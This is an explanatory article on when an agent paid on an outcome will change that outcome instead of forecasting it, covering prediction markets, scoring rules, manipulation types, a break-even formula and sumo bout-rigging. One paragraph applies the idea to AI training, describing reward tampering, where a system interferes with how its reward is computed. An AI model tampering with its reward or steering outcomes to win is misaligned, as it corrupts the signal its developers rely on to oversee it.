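# When an agent paid on an outcome will change the outcome instead of forecasting it

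## What it means to pay an agent on an outcome

An outcome-linked reward is a payment or score that depends on which state of the world occurs, or on which state someone records. Examples include winnings from bets, forecasting prizes, sales bonuses and the rewards that developers use to train AI systems. An agent can try to earn such a reward by predicting the outcome or by bringing it about. Bringing it about is an intervention, which is an action that changes the outcome or record that determines the reward.

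On October 30, 2025, Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended the company's quarterly earnings call by reading out the words "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3." Users of Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest platforms for betting on events, had bet on which words people would say during the call. Such bets are called mention markets, and Bloomberg Law's *Coinbase CEO Stunt Exposes Prediction Market Vulnerability* (2025) put the size of this one at $84,000. Fortune (2025) ran the episode as its meme of the moment and asked whether market manipulation is funny. Coinbase's own revenue from prediction markets passed an annualized $200 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Coinbase Says Prediction Markets Are Among Its Fastest Growers* (Tupikova, 2026).

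The sums at stake on the call were small, and probably nobody suffered much. But the case is unusually clear, because the speaker changed the outcome in a few seconds and no forecaster, however skilled, could have competed with that.

### How the payments work

The bets on the call were binary contracts. A binary contract pays $1 if a stated event occurs and nothing otherwise. *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities* (Macey and Enriques, 2026) gives the example of a contract on an incumbent's re-election that trades at 62 cents. A trader who buys 100 of these pays $62 and either makes $38 or loses the $62. If the trader thinks the incumbent has a 70 percent chance, the expected profit is 0.70 × 38 − 0.30 × 62, which is $8. In general, someone who buys N contracts at price p and believes the event has probability q expects a profit of N(q − p) before fees. In the example, the expected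 profit is zero when q is 62 percent, and when q is lower, the trader does better by betting against re-election.

A prediction market is a market in such contracts. Observers read the price as the probability of the event. Anyone who thinks 62 cents is too low has a reason to buy, and buying pushes the price up. If traders with good news about the incumbent push the price to 70 cents, a newspaper can report a 70 percent chance without knowing who the traders are or what they learned. The money a trader wins comes from other traders, because for every contract bought at 62 cents, someone on the other side has put up the remaining 38.

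The price only approximates a probability. Macey and Enriques cite a study by Bürgi, Deng and Whelan of more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi. It found the prices informative but skewed, with cheap contracts winning substantially less often than their prices implied. Prices can also move very fast when somebody knows something. Contracts on the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize went from below 2 percent to well above 70 percent in the hours before the announcement.

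A principal, the person or body that sets the reward, can also pay a single forecaster for a probability, without a market. The obvious formula, which pays $100 times the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70 percent chance expects $58 (0.70 × $70 + 0.30 × $30) from reporting that belief, but $70 from claiming the event is certain.

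A proper scoring rule removes this temptation. It is a payment formula under which a risk-neutral forecaster who cannot affect the event gets the highest score on average by reporting their true probability. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives two standard families of these rules, one based on the logarithm of the reported probability and one based on squares. The Brier score, which belongs to the second family, deducts the squared difference between the reported probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. For a report of 80 percent, the deduction is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. With a money scale S of $100, these deductions are $4 and $64.

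For a forecaster who believes in a 70 percent chance, the two formulas compare as follows.

| Reported probability | Expected payment, naive formula | Expected deduction, Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | $54 | $22 |
| 70% | $58 | $21 |
| 80% | $62 | $22 |
| 100% | $70 | $30 |

The expected deduction is smallest when the forecaster reports honestly. If the true probability is q and the report is r, the expected deduction is S × [(r − q)² + q(1 − q)]. The forecaster can bring the first term to zero by reporting q. The second term measures how uncertain the event is, and no choice of report will shrink it. If S is $100 and q is 70 percent, it adds $21 to the expected deduction.

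A forecaster who can make the event certain, and then reports 100 percent, loses nothing. The definition of a proper scoring rule therefore needs the words "who cannot affect the event", and switching to another proper rule does not solve the problem. Chen and Kash restate a theorem under which a rule is strictly proper only if the truthful forecaster's expected score, plotted against the true probability, is a strictly convex (upward-bending) curve. At least one end of such a curve is higher than every point between the ends. So, before the cost of intervening, every strictly proper rule pays an agent more for making the event either certain to happen or certain not to happen than it would expect to earn by truthfully reporting the original uncertainty.

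The economist Robin Hanson showed that a proper scoring rule becomes a prediction market when traders share it. Each trader replaces the current probability with a new one and receives the improvement in score, or pays for the deterioration. For example, suppose the market uses the Brier score on a $100 scale and a trader moves the probability from 62 to 70 percent. If the event happens, the deduction falls from $14.44 to $9 and the trader gains $5.44. If it doesn't, the deduction rises from $38.44 to $49 and the trader loses $10.56. A trader who believes the probability is 70 percent expects to gain 64 cents from this move, and would expect less from stopping short of 70 or going past it.

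### Paying for a result and paying for information

None of this makes intervention bad in itself. Whether the principal should mind depends on what the principal wanted to buy.

Suppose a company pays a salesperson $1,000 if the quarter's sales reach a target. It also pays an analyst to forecast the probability that they will, with the pay set by the forecast's Brier score. The salesperson visits more customers and raises the chance from 40 to 70 percent, which is the kind of intervention the bonus was for. The analyst, who has reported a 10 percent chance, asks a friendly customer to delay an order until the next quarter. Sales miss the target, and the analyst gets an almost perfect score. The company has lost a sale that quarter and paid for a forecast that reflected the analyst's plans rather than anything about its customers.

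Real arrangements are often less tidy. Chen and Kash mention firms whose employees trade in an internal prediction market on a product's launch date, although some of those employees could delay the launch. The firm set up the market to get information, and an employee who delayed the launch to win a bet would corrupt that information. But the firm would hardly object to an engineer who bet on an early launch and then worked weekends to win. An assessor therefore has to ask whether the reward gives the agent a reason to change the event and, if so, in which direction.

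Public prediction markets are on the information side. Macey and Enriques argue that the forecast is the only thing of social value these markets produce, since they finance no businesses and every dollar won is a dollar somebody else lost. They therefore distinguish sharply between knowing an outcome and controlling it. Prosecutors allege that a Google engineer used the company's confidential search rankings to make about $1.2 million on contracts about those rankings. Macey and Enriques think Google has a real complaint because the information belonged to it, but that people who only read the price have none, because informed trading of this kind moves the price toward the truth. They concede that well-informed traders can drive others away, but think the platforms can handle that problem.

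Armstrong had a different kind of advantage on the earnings call, because he could choose which words to say. Before the call, the price of a bet that someone would say "staking" could at best have reflected what people knew about how Coinbase executives talk. That knowledge is useless once a speaker decides to read out the list of words being bet on, and the price can then be right only if traders anticipate the stunt.

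### Manipulation by action, by information and by trade

The usual classification of manipulation comes from Allen and Gale (1992), who divided stock market manipulation by method into action-based, information-based and trade-based types.

Action-based manipulation changes what the price or payment depends on. *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation* (Pirrong, 2017) retells Allen and Gale's example of the American Steel and Wire Company. Its managers sold the company's shares short, so they would profit if the price fell, and then announced that the mills were shutting down. The price dropped, the managers bought the shares back, and the mills reopened. Pirrong adds a more modern possibility, in which a power generator could declare an outage to raise the price of electricity and collect on a derivative.

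Information-based manipulation uses false or misleading statements and doesn't change the company's operations. *Stock Market Manipulations* (Aggarwal and Wu, 2006) describes Jonathan Lebed, a New Jersey teenager who made $800,000 by manipulating stocks 11 times through posts on internet message boards.

In trade-based manipulation, the manipulator buys and then sells, without any visible act or lie. Buying drives the price up and selling drives it back down, so the manipulator tends to buy high and sell low. Allen and Gale proved that the strategy can still be profitable, even for a trader who knows nothing, provided other investors think there is some chance that the trader is informed. Those investors cannot tell whether a large buyer is a manipulator or has found an undervalued company. Whether trade-based manipulation could be profitable was the open question at the time. According to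 the abstract of Allen and Gale's working paper, *Stock Price Manipulation*, the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 had already made it illegal for managers to sell their own firm's shares short and for anyone to release false information about a firm.

The boundaries between these types of manipulation are not entirely firm. In a corner, a trader buys nearly all the available supply and dictates the price to those who must have it. Pirrong thinks one could plausibly call this action-based, while Macey and Enriques classify it as trade-based. One person can also use several methods at once. The US derivatives regulator found that George Santos, a former congressman, traded a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the 2026 State of the Union address while posting misleading statements about his plan to attend. The posts were information-based manipulation, and his control over whether he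 attended also gave him the means for action-based manipulation.

Action-based manipulation is easier with binary contracts than with shares, while trade-based manipulation is harder. Few shareholders can alter the fortunes of a large company, so Macey and Enriques regard action-based manipulation as almost unknown in securities markets. But one person can decide the outcome of a contract on a single word, a single pitch or someone's attendance. A trader can push a contract from 62 to 75 cents by buying heavily, but it will still pay either 1 dollar or nothing, so the trader profits from the push only by selling before the contract settles.

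Two narrower terms are useful for bets and forecasts. Outcome manipulation means changing the event, or its recorded value, to win a bet on it. Price manipulation means trading to move the market price without changing the event. A lie can serve price manipulation if it fools other traders, or outcome manipulation if it fools the official who decides how the contract pays.

### Changing the event and changing its record

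Every contract pays on a settlement value, the recorded number or ruling that decides who is paid, rather than directly on an event. In a mention market, the event is somebody saying the word, and the settlement value is the platform's ruling that somebody said it. Armstrong changed the event, and the record of it was accurate. A trader with no access to the call might instead have tried to get a doctored transcript accepted. Macey and Enriques point to the same weakness in contracts where an employee can choose which source resolves a dispute, or where a trader can push a price during the short window when the platform reads it.

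One of the two routes can take far more resources than the other. A second, independent measurement will usually expose a false record, but it won't expose a changed event, because the record of that event is true.

The distinction also matters to a principal who pays for a result. The company with the sales target wants its salesperson to increase actual sales, not to book an order that the customer has privately agreed to cancel next month.

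Developers who train an AI system by reinforcement learning also reward it based on outcomes. A program or a human rater scores what the system did, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. This reward resembles the sales bonus because the developer wants the system to act on the world and get a result. Reward tampering, in which the system interferes with the process that computes or delivers its reward, is like falsifying the order book.

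### The questions an assessor asks

Six questions can help someone judge whether a particular reward will lead an agent to forecast an outcome or change it. The Coinbase call gives a first idea of what the answers look like.

1. How large is the stake? The $84,000 was the size of the whole market, so any one trader stood to win less. A small stake is reassuring only if intervening costs something.
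2. What does the event cost to move? Armstrong needed a few seconds and a tolerance for ridicule. Fixing a football match means paying players.
3. What does the record cost to move? On a public call with many listeners, a false transcript would have been hard to pass off. A settlement value taken from one thinly traded price is a softer target.
4. Do others cancel the effect? Nobody on the call could unsay a word. In a traded market, people who spot a distorted price can profit by pushing it back.
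5. What can the agent influence? Armstrong had complete control of the outcome and most bettors had none. Some forecasters fall in between, because publishing a forecast can itself change the probability of what it forecasts.
6. Which safeguard fits? For words that a single executive controls, Macey and Enriques would have exchanges refuse to list the contract. That remedy is cheap because so little forecasting value goes with it, and it is no use to a principal who cannot do without the reward.

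## Comparing the profit from forecasting with the profit from intervening

Stake, influence and cost fit into one inequality that shows when changing an outcome pays better than predicting it. Take an agent who can buy N binary contracts at price p. As a forecaster, the agent spends k on information, concludes that the event has probability q, and expects to earn N(q − p) − k. As an intervener, the agent skips the research and acts on the event, which raises its probability to q'. Acting costs c, and with probability d someone catches the agent, who then pays a penalty F. The expected profit from intervening is N(q' − p) − c − dF. Subtracting one profit from the other shows that intervening pays better when

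N(q' − q) > c + dF − k.

This break-even condition and the worked examples below are simple arithmetic rather than published findings, except where an example uses a named source's numbers.

Suppose a company's internal prediction market lists a contract that pays $1 if a product launch slips past June 30, and the contract trades at 62 cents. An employee could spend $30 worth of time asking the teams about their progress, and would then estimate a 70 percent chance of delay. The employee could instead hold up a component. That would raise the chance of delay to 95 percent, cost $150 in effort and awkward explanations, and carry a 5 percent risk of a $1,000 penalty.

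| Contracts held | Expected profit from forecasting | Expected profit from intervening |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | $10 | −$35 |
| 680 | $24.40 | $24.40 |
| 1,000 | $50 | $130 |

The intervention adds 25 cents to the expected value of each contract and costs $170 more than the research, so the two options break even at 680 contracts. If the employee has already done the research, the $30 is spent either way, so the break-even point rises to 800 contracts.

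The forecaster and the intervener both pay the price, so it does not appear in the condition, but it still determines whether either option beats staying out of the market. If the research cost $100 and the employee held 500 contracts, intervening would beat forecasting, but both options would lose money. The price also determines how many contracts a fixed budget buys, which matters a great deal.

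*Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (Nechepurenko, 2026) contains the closest published counterpart to this comparison. Nechepurenko calculates the value of influencing an event as the position times the change in the event's probability, minus the costs of acting, of detection and punishment, and of executing the trades. A separate condition covers people who trade on information.

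The paper is mainly about borrowing. If a bribe costs the same whatever the size of the bet, a trader who can borrow enough money can place a bet large enough to make the bribe profitable. In the launch example, with the research already done, an employee with enough cash for 200 contracts would have to borrow three dollars for each dollar of their own to buy 800. Borrowing also helps informed traders, because a larger position spreads the cost of information over more contracts and makes a smaller edge worth trading on.

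Nechepurenko does not estimate any of these quantities for real events, and objects to ranking types of events by invented cost figures. The $150 and the 5 percent in the launch example are invented and only illustrate the formula.

### What goes into each term

The left side of the condition is a product, so a large bet gives someone no reason to intervene if they cannot change the event's probability. Robin Hanson's chapter on foul play in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006) describes Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber. In 2002 Duronio put $20,000 into options that would pay if the company's stock fell, then set off a logic bomb in a thousand of its computers. The attack did $3 million in damage, but the company had backups of its data and its shares held their value. Duronio did not escape detection for long. He had a stake in the outcome, but his intervention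 left q' no higher than q.

The cost c depends on the agent as well as the event. Armstrong needed only a few seconds to get the word "staking" into Coinbase's earnings call. Another trader would have had to persuade him to say it, or break into the call. Hanson makes a similar point about project deadlines, which many individual employees could cause a company to miss. An assessor therefore needs the cost for each person who could both act and hold a position, and the lowest of those costs matters most.

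Besides a bribe or effort, c can be a trading loss. For contracts on asset prices, *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes a manipulator who trades the asset itself near settlement and risks losing money to better-informed traders.

Whether a small stake is safe depends on how c grows with the size of the intervention. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007) believe their *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* was the first formal analysis of the problem in such markets. In their model, traders bet on a project at the company they work for, and the cost of pushing the outcome rises smoothly from zero, slowly at first. Everyone who holds a position pushes the outcome at least slightly in its favor, because the cost of the first bit of effort is almost zero. With a fixed cost, as in Nechepurenko's main result, traders with small positions don't intervene at all.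 Keeping stakes small is therefore better protection against bribing a referee, which resembles the fixed-cost case, than against working slowly, which resembles the smooth one.

The penalty F includes any fine and the loss of a job or reputation. If F is a fixed sum, the gain from a large enough position always outweighs it. If the platform also cancels the winnings of anyone it catches, the expected loss grows with the position, and the intervener collects on each contract with probability q'(1 − d) instead of q'. In the launch example, a 27 percent chance of detection would bring that probability below the forecaster's 70 percent, and forecasting would be more profitable at every position size.

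The last term, k, is what the intervener saves by not doing research. A textbook section, *The Value of Information and Control*, explains that information never has negative value to a decision-maker, who can always ignore it, and that its value is the most the decision-maker should pay for it. In its example, a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella has an expected utility of 77 without knowing the weather and 91 knowing it, so the knowledge is worth at most 14. When information costs more than it is worth, a sensible agent does not buy it, and the alternative to intervening is not to bet. Events that are hard to predict and easy to influence are therefore especially vulnerable to intervention, because the difficulty of prediction leaves a forecaster very little profit without reducing the intervener's.

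### Perfect foresight against perfect control

The break-even condition assumes that q is known. In practice, a forecaster who pays for research does not know what it will show, and can bet on either side after seeing the result. A cleaner comparison is between an agent who will learn the outcome in advance and one who can choose it.

Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, define the two motives precisely. They draw an agent's situation as a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects, with special nodes for the agent's decision and its reward. The agent has an observation incentive for a variable if learning its value before deciding would raise the expected reward, and an intervention incentive if being able to set that value would raise it.

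One of their examples is a system that recommends how much a person should eat, based on a step counter, and is rewarded for the person's fitness. The system would benefit from observing whether the person's gym clothes are dirty, since that is evidence of exercise. It would gain nothing from controlling the clothes, because dirtying them without exercise would not make the person fitter. Someone betting on an event, by contrast, would benefit from both observing the event and controlling it.

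The graphs show which incentives can exist but not how large they are. To measure them, Ezawa (2013), in *Value of Evidence on Influence Diagrams*, calculates how much better or worse off the decision-maker would be if each possible outcome were certain and they responded to it in the best way. The value of perfect information is the probability-weighted average of these figures, and the value of control is the largest of them.

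Ezawa illustrates this with a space mission that has a 60 percent chance of success on either Mars or Venus. Success is worth 50 on Mars and 100 on Venus, while failure is worth 10 on Mars and −10 on Venus. Without further information, Venus is the best choice, with an expected value of 56. If success were certain, the planners would choose Venus and get 100, which is 44 more than 56. If failure were certain, they would choose Mars and get 10, which is 46 less than 56. The value of perfect information is 0.6 × 44 − 0.4 × 46, or 8, and the value of control is 44.

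Before costs, perfect control over an event is worth at least as much as perfect foresight about it. With foresight, an agent's expected profit is an average over the possible outcomes, which cannot exceed the profit from the best one, and control lets the agent choose that outcome. The two are worth the same only when every possible outcome, once known, pays equally well.

Under the Brier score, an honest forecaster with no further information expects a deduction of S × q(1 − q). A forecaster who learns the outcome in advance, or controls it, can report 0 or 100 percent and lose nothing. Foresight and control therefore each add S × q(1 − q) to the expected payment, and control is more profitable if its cost, c + dF, is less than the cost of foresight, k. Either is worth most at even odds, when it adds a quarter of S. If S is $100, an agent would lose money by spending more than $25 on either.

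Bets are different. Suppose an agent has a budget B and the price p is accurate, meaning it equals the event's true probability. An agent with foresight buys whichever side will win. With probability p that side is the event, so the agent buys B/p contracts and makes a profit of B(1 − p)/p. With probability 1 − p it is the other side, and the profit is Bp/(1 − p). The average profit is B(1 − p) + Bp = B at any price. An agent who can force the event makes B(1 − p)/p every time. With a budget of $1,000, the profits before costs are as follows.

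| Price of the event | Perfect foresight, on average | Forcing the event |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $0.25 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| $0.10 | $1,000 | $9,000 |
| $0.02 | $1,000 | $49,000 |

At a price of 10 cents, the agent with foresight usually learns that the event will not happen, and makes $111 by betting against it. One time in ten it learns that the event will happen, and makes $9,000. The agent with control makes $9,000 every time by betting on the event and causing it. At prices above 50 cents, an agent with full control does best by betting against the event and preventing it, because that side of the bet is then cheaper.

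This suggests that control has the greatest advantage over knowledge on long shots, but an event may be trading at 10 cents because it is hard to bring about, in which case c will be high. Ottaviani and Sørensen also seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that the incentive to manipulate is strongest for traders who think the odds are close to even. In their model, a given effort multiplies the odds by a fixed factor, which changes the probability most near 50 percent.

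The two results are compatible. An agent with a fixed number of contracts gains more from intervening when the odds are even, but an agent with a fixed budget gains more when the outcome is a long shot, because the contracts are cheaper and it can buy more of them. Suppose an effort triples the odds, so that a 50 percent chance becomes 75 percent and a 10 percent chance becomes 25 percent. For an agent holding 1,000 contracts that each pay $1, the expected gain is $250 in the first case and $150 in the second. An agent with $1,000 to spend can buy 2,000 contracts at 50 cents or 10,000 at 10 cents, so its expected gain is $500 in the first case and $1,500 in the second.

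### The curve behind information and control

Under a proper scoring rule, an honest forecaster's expected score is a convex function G(q) of the probability q, and we can use this function to calculate the value of both information and intervention. If the principal pays S minus the Brier deduction, then G(q) = S × [1 − q(1 − q)]. With S at $100, this gives the following values.

| Probability q | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | 100% |
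|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G(q) | $100 | $91 | $79 | $75 | $79 | $91 | $100 |

The curve is convex for every proper rule. Each possible report has an expected score that is a straight line when plotted against the true probability, q. A report of 70 percent, for example, earns $91 if the event happens and $51 if it does not, so its expected score is 51 + 40q dollars. Under a proper rule, an honest report earns the highest expected score available at the true probability. The curve is therefore the upper edge of all these lines, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines can never bend downward. Chen and Kash use the same step to prove their more general theorem about forecasts that inform a decision.

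A forecaster who can move the probability from q to q', and who then reports q', gains G(q') − G(q), which replaces N(q' − q) in the break-even condition. Moving an event from 70 to 90 percent earns $12, and moving it from 70 to 50 percent loses $4. Moving it from 30 to 70 percent earns nothing, but would earn $40 for someone holding 100 contracts. The Brier score therefore pays more as the probability nears either 0 or 100 percent, and an agent with only partial control may gain little. *Describing and Valuing Interventions That Observe or Control Decision Situations* shows a similar pattern in decision analysis generally, where perfect control can be valuable while somewhat imperfect control is worth little. Principals can also choose proper rules with less symmetrical curves, including some that remove the incentive to sabotage.

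The incentive changes once the forecaster can no longer revise the report. The expected score then changes linearly with the event's probability, as if the forecaster held contracts. For each $100 of S, a report of 70 percent pays $40 more if the event happens than if it doesn't, which is equivalent to holding 40 contracts. The analyst who reported a 10 percent chance of meeting the sales target in effect held 80 contracts against the target for each $100 of S. A report of 50 percent gives the forecaster no stake in the outcome.

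A forecaster can also gain by making the outcome certain when the forecast is a quantity rather than a probability. *Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a manager who predicts when a task will be finished and a worker who controls how fast it goes. If the company scores the manager on squared error and pays the worker more for a longer forecast, the two can agree on a long estimate, and the worker can slow down to meet it exactly. Suppose a task would take 8 or 12 days at full speed, with equal probability. An honest forecast of 10 days has a squared error of 4 either way. A forecast of 12 days has no error if the worker always finishes on the twelfth day, and the worker loses nothing by slowing down.

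A forecaster who advises on a decision may be able to influence which option the principal picks. Hudson points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that rewarding the forecaster for accuracy creates an incentive to steer the principal toward actions with more predictable results. Suppose one marketing campaign has a 50 percent chance of success and another has 10 percent. Under a Brier score scaled to $100, the forecaster expects $16 more if the company picks the second campaign, which will probably fail.

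The same curve gives the value of better information. Research moves the forecaster from a prior probability to a posterior probability, which depends on what the research finds. Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022), in *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, define the incentive to do the research as the average value of G at the posterior minus its value at the prior. For a quadratic rule such as the Brier score, this equals S times the variance of the posterior. If the prior is 50 percent and the research will move it to 30 or 70 percent with equal probability, the variance is 0.04 and the research is worth $4. If the research will reveal the outcome for certain, the variance is q(1 − q), which gives the $25 from before.

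Four dollars is a weak incentive on a $100 scale, and Li and colleagues study how a principal could strengthen it. They find that when the maximum score is fixed, the best curve for motivating a single piece of research is a V with its point at the prior. With a prior of 50 percent, this means paying $100 if the side the forecaster called more likely wins. The same research is then worth $20 instead of $4.

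If the forecaster can affect the event, a principal who uses the V-shaped rule to get more research also pays more for intervention. Pushing the probability from 50 to 70 percent is worth $20 instead of $4, and forcing the outcome is worth $50 instead of $25. Li and colleagues designed the rule for forecasters who can only learn about the event.

### Testing the assumptions

The break-even condition assumes that the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about average profit. Relaxing this assumption can favor either forecasting or intervening. For example, the condition ranks three agents equally if each buys 1,000 contracts at 62 cents and makes an average of $80. A forecaster with a free 70 percent estimate wins $380 with probability 0.7 and loses $620 otherwise. An intervener who pays $300 to make the event certain earns $80 for sure. A second intervener makes the event certain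 at no upfront cost but has a 3 percent chance of a $10,000 penalty.

A cautious agent would prefer the sure $80, so risk aversion makes cheap, safe control more attractive than forecasting. But when intervening carries a rare, large penalty, the standard deviation of profit is $1,706, compared with $458 for forecasting. Risk aversion therefore discourages interventions whose main drawback is a small chance of a disaster such as prison. Ottaviani and Sørensen's traders are all risk-averse but still push the event toward their bets.

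The condition also assumes that the agent can buy any number of contracts without moving the price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) notes that early research relied heavily on platforms that limited each trader to a few thousand dollars, and that without such limits a single trader may be large enough to affect the price. In a thin market, nobody will sell 10,000 contracts at 10 cents, so the $9,000 profit from forcing a long shot is an upper limit.

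A moving price also reduces the forecaster's profit, often by more. The forecaster stops buying when the price reaches q, while the intervener can keep buying at a profit until it reaches q'. In Hanson's shared version of the Brier score, with S set to $100, a trader who moves the price from 62 to 70 percent based on an honest estimate expects to earn 64 cents. A trader who can make the event certain moves the price from 62 to 100 percent and earns $14.44.

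At a price of 10 percent, control earns nine times as much as foresight in this market, as it did with a fixed budget. Forcing the event earns $81, while perfect foresight earns $81 one time in ten and $1 otherwise, for an average of $9. Foresight and control were equally valuable to the lone forecaster because the score did not depend on anybody else's estimate. This market pays for improvements on the current price, and a surprising outcome leaves more room for improvement.

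*On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014) models a market in which traders move the price and then decide the outcome. Two people, Alice and Bob, each have some private information. Alice trades first, Bob may trade after her, and then both vote. The contract pays the average of the two votes, and its price starts at 50 cents.

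If Alice pushes the price above 50 cents, her best vote is yes, whatever her private information. If Bob trades, his vote also depends on Alice's price, not on his own information. With a quadratic scoring rule, he pushes the price to a dollar and votes yes if she left it between 50 and 75 cents. If she left it above 75 cents, he does better by trading it back to 50 and voting no. When Bob is likely enough to trade, Alice therefore sets the price at exactly 75 or 25 cents, so that both of them profit. That price reveals which vote she thought Bob's information was more likely to favor, but not how confident she was.

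Even a small chance that Bob will trade can produce this result. In one example, where Alice thinks Bob's information has a 75 percent chance of favoring yes, a probability of about 5 percent that he will trade is enough. The model gives each person half the power over the outcome and assumes voting is free, so it describes a small committee much better than a national election. It still shows that taking a position can change what an agent does later, even if the agent based the position on honest information.

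Other people's interventions also affect q'. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, optimists work to help the project and pessimists work to hinder it. Their efforts partly cancel, but usually not completely, because the trader whose estimate is closer to 50 percent works harder. An agent who calculates q' without allowing for opponents will overestimate the gain from intervening. The traders themselves bear the loss from the effort that cancels out.

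The condition has no term for conscience. If an agent would need $500 to overcome their scruples about an act, we can add $500 to c, but market data don't reveal that amount. Sabotage is rare in stock markets, which might suggest that the amount is usually large. Hanson's later blog post *Market Sabotage is Rare* lists very few cases besides that of Duronio, a trader who shorted a European company's stock in 2010 and poisoned its chief executive. The executive survived, and the police caught Duronio.

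Hanson explains the rarity mostly by practical obstacles. Stock prices move for many reasons, so a saboteur needs a series of attacks to be fairly confident of a profit. People who can commit one attack can seldom commit a series, and an investor who recruits several saboteurs risks exposure with each new contact. If this explanation is right, the record for stocks is weak evidence that people will hold back when an intervention is easy, looks harmless and is certain to work. According to the post, the risk is probably substantial where events are far easier to influence than the value of a company. People presumably also have much weaker moral objections to saying a word on a call than to poisoning someone.

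Finally, the condition covers a single event, but forecasting skill carries over to others. Suppose a forecaster spends $3,000 on a statistical model and uses it for 100 similar bets. The cost per bet is $30, the figure in the launch example. Someone who could use the model only once would have to include the whole $3,000 in k, and might find that only intervention is profitable. Platforms that offer many similar questions therefore make forecasting more attractive relative to intervening.

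An intervener usually pays the cost c again for every event, and the risk of being caught accumulates. If each intervention independently has a 5 percent chance of being detected, the chance of being caught at least once in 20 interventions is 64 percent. Being caught may also end the agent's access to the market, and it would then lose any profit it could have made on future bets.

Some interventions can be reused across contracts. Nechepurenko counts the cost of acquiring access as a fixed cost, and the same corrupted official or compromised data feed may be usable for many contracts. An executive who speaks on every earnings call doesn't have to buy access.

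## Measuring the stake

In the break-even condition, N is the number of contracts an agent holds in one market, but the agent often has other money that depends on the same event. The full stake is the value of all the agent's positions if the event happens, minus their value if it does not. These positions include wages, bonuses, shares, debts and side deals, some of which may offset others.

Suppose the employee in the launch example holds 1,000 contracts that pay if the launch is late, but will also get a $600 bonus if it is on time. Holding up the component costs $170 more than doing the research, and the contracts alone would make that profitable. But the bonus reduces the employee's stake in a delay to $400. Raising the chance of delay by 25 points is then worth only $100, so the employee does better to leave the component alone. A colleague who holds no contracts could have a larger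 stake, for example if a delay would bring $2,000 in overtime.

### Rewards that jump at a threshold

A reward that is modest on average can still create a large stake at one point. In the top ranks of Japanese sumo, each wrestler fights 15 bouts per tournament. A wrestler who wins eight is guaranteed to rise in the rankings, while one who wins only seven falls. Duggan and Levitt (2002), in *Winning Isn't Everything*, calculated that a typical extra win moves a wrestler up about 3 places, but the eighth moves him up about 11. They estimated that each place is worth roughly $3,000 a year. If a change in rank lasts a year, the eighth win is worth about $33,000 and most others about $9,000.

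On the last day of a tournament, a wrestler with seven wins and seven losses has about $33,000 at stake, and an opponent who already has eight wins has about $9,000. Both wrestlers would gain if the opponent agreed to lose for any payment between those two amounts.

To test whether wrestlers made such deals, Duggan and Levitt examined almost every official bout in the top ranks between January 1989 and January 2000, more than 32,000 bouts. They compared bouts in which exactly one wrestler was near the threshold with all other bouts. In the strictest version, they compared each of these bouts only with other meetings of the same two wrestlers, so a lasting difference in ability could not explain the result.

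On the last day, wrestlers who needed one more win won about 25 percentage points more often than expected. The excess was about 15 points a day earlier and 11 points the day before that, and there was no significant excess on day 11. Over whole tournaments, 26 percent of wrestlers finished with exactly eight wins and only 12 percent with seven, although the two totals would be equally common if every bout were a coin toss. If rigging explains the whole last-day excess, about half of the last-day bouts in which a wrestler needed one more win were rigged, because that wrestler would win all of the rigged bouts and half of the others, or 75 percent overall.

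The next time the same two wrestlers met, the one who had been near the threshold won about 7 percentage points less often than expected. By the following meeting, the results were back to normal. The dip appeared only when the wrestler near the threshold had won the earlier bout, since a wrestler who had lost it had no favor to return. Trying harder when there was more to gain could also explain the excess wins in the earlier bouts, but it would not explain the later dip.

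Two former wrestlers had also publicly named 29 wrestlers as corrupt and 14 as clean. When two of the wrestlers named as corrupt met, the one who needed the win won 26 percentage points more often than usual. Bouts involving a clean wrestler showed no significant excess, even though a clean wrestler has just as much reason to try hard for an eighth win. The excess also disappeared when the opponent was in the running for a prize, and in three tournaments held amid press reports of rigging. The result on press reports rests on few bouts and was not statistically significant in one of the three versions of the analysis. The reversal at the next meeting is much harder to explain without rigging.

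Wrestlers who threw bouts probably received more than returned favors. Duggan and Levitt estimate that a wrestler who threw a bout got back about two-thirds of a win, which seems too little. They mention rumors of cash payments but have no evidence of them. Wrestlers in training, who have little to gain from rigging a bout, have shown no statistically detectable sign of it.

An assessor should therefore measure the stake at the agent's current score rather than use the average reward. On the last day of the quarter, one more order is worth $1,000 to a salesperson who is one order short of a $1,000 bonus, but almost nothing to a colleague who is ten short. A binary contract on a number, such as whether sales will pass a target, has the same jump in payoff, so its holders have the most to gain from a small change in the number when it is close to the threshold. Duggan and Levitt point out that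 removing the jump would remove the incentive, but they suggest that the sumo authorities might want to keep the jump because it makes otherwise unimportant bouts in the last days of a tournament worth watching.

### A $1 million payment and $333 million of insurance

The wrestler who throws a bout gains nothing from the result itself. He loses on purpose because someone with a larger stake in the result will pay him. In 2017, an investment fund made a similar deal, for much larger sums, with the American homebuilder Hovnanian.

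The deal depended on credit default swaps, which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer of a swap makes regular payments, and the seller pays out if the company fails to pay what it owes. The payout is the difference between the face value of the debt and the market price of the company's cheapest bond. A buyer needn't own any of the debt, so the swaps on a company can add up to far more than the missed payment that triggers them.

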